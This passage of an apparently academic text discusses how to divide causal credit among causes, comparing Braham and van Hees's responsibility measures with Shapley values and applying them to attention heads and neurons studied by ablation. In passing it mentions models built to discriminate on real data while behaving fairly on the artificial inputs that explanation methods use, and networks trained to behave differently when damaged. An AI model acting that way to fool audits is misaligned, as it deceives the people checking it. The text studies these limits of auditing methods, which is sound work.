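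The published version of Braham and van Hees's theory avoids this by treating each unit of toxin as a separate action and adding up the shares of a firm's actions. The largest polluter's share then rises from 6/16 to 7/16. But the units are all equal, so the method divides the blame in proportion to the amount dumped. Splitting the four heads into units of 1 would likewise give them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and would again give B and C different shares even though they are interchangeable.

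#### Who took part

Felsenthal and Machover argue that only conditions that actually occurred should count. In their example, Ms Borgia poisons Giovanni's mushrooms but not his wine, and he consumes both and dies. Drinking the wine was not a cause of his death, though it would have been if she had poisoned it. They therefore calculate responsibility only among the voters who voted yes. Otherwise, a voter who was decisive in the actual vote could get less responsibility than one who was not.

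A better calculation for a single output might include only the components that supported the answer in that run, and hold idle backups at their normal outputs. An active head with an idle backup would then score 1, and the backup 0. The researcher would first need to measure what each component contributed, for example through its direct effect on the logit.

Philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) discusses the claim that it does and names Braham and van Hees among its supporters. The counts do not depend on this claim. Even if causation is all-or-nothing, one component can still be necessary in more sufficient sets than another.

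### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

Most criticism of Shapley explanations concerns a model's input features, such as a loan applicant's income and age. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) raises objections that largely apply to components too.

The coalitions can be unrealistic. If one feature is always the product of two others, replacing only the product creates an input unlike anything in the training data. Researchers have exploited this by building models that discriminate on real data but behave fairly on the artificial inputs, which makes the explanations look fair. Using only realistic combinations avoids such inputs, but it can credit a feature the model ignores because that feature is correlated with one the model uses.

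The best defense of using damaged networks to measure components' credit is that researchers must study them to find out what backup components can do. Keeping each component with high probability and taking replacement values from similar prompts also limits the damage. This defense does not cover a network trained to behave differently when damaged.

Credit also depends on which redundant features count as players. If a sensitive feature is perfectly correlated with a harmless one, two fairness audits of the same model can give different results depending on whether they include both. Frye and colleagues proposed averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a redundant effect gets no credit. A transformer's layers provide such an order. But this rule misdescribes cooperation between heads. If an early and a late head are both necessary, the late head gets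 all the credit, because it always completes the pair.

The additivity axiom is harder to defend for a single event. Braham and van Hees point out that combining two games creates a new causal structure, whose causal shares need not follow from those in the original games. They raise a similar doubt about the transfer axiom. In an ablation experiment, however, the indices have meaning without the axioms, because each is an average of effects that a researcher can measure.

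Kumar and colleagues also describe a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Replacing any feature with its average makes the expected product zero, so all features get equal credit, however large their values. Equal credit is sensible as a measure of which features are necessary for the product, but not of which change would affect it most.

People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values for features compare a prediction with the average prediction, which may not match any real case. For neurons and attention heads, the researcher can choose the comparison by choosing what value replaces a component's activity. For example, to study why the network chose Mary rather than John, the researcher can substitute activity from a matching sentence with the names reversed.

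People also prefer to cite necessary causes. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. When both mutations are present, only the temperature is necessary. The Shapley value favours the temperature, giving it 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, although Kumar and colleagues see the preference for necessary causes as incompatible with dividing credit among all three.

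An input can have a positive value even when increasing it would lower the score. If a score is 2 − (x − 1)² and x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then a person with x = 1 has a Shapley value of 2, yet any change in x would lower the score. Similarly, an index based on ablation measures the effect of removing a head, so a high value does not show that amplifying the head's output would improve the answer. Testing that requires a separate experiment.

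The most direct challenge comes from proofs about functions with yes-or-no inputs, in which a feature counts as relevant if its value belongs to some minimal set that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes such results partly to counting sets of features that should be excluded.

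This cannot happen in a voting game among components, where a component is relevant if it belongs to a minimal winning coalition. Suppose component i has a swing, meaning that it turns some losing coalition S into a winning one by joining it. The enlarged coalition contains a minimal winning coalition, which must include i because every subset of S loses. Conversely, every member of a minimal winning coalition has a swing, because the coalition loses without it. Both indices are therefore above zero for every relevant component and zero for every irrelevant one. The proof depends on monotonicity, so it does not cover cases such as Ghorbani and Zou's two neurons.
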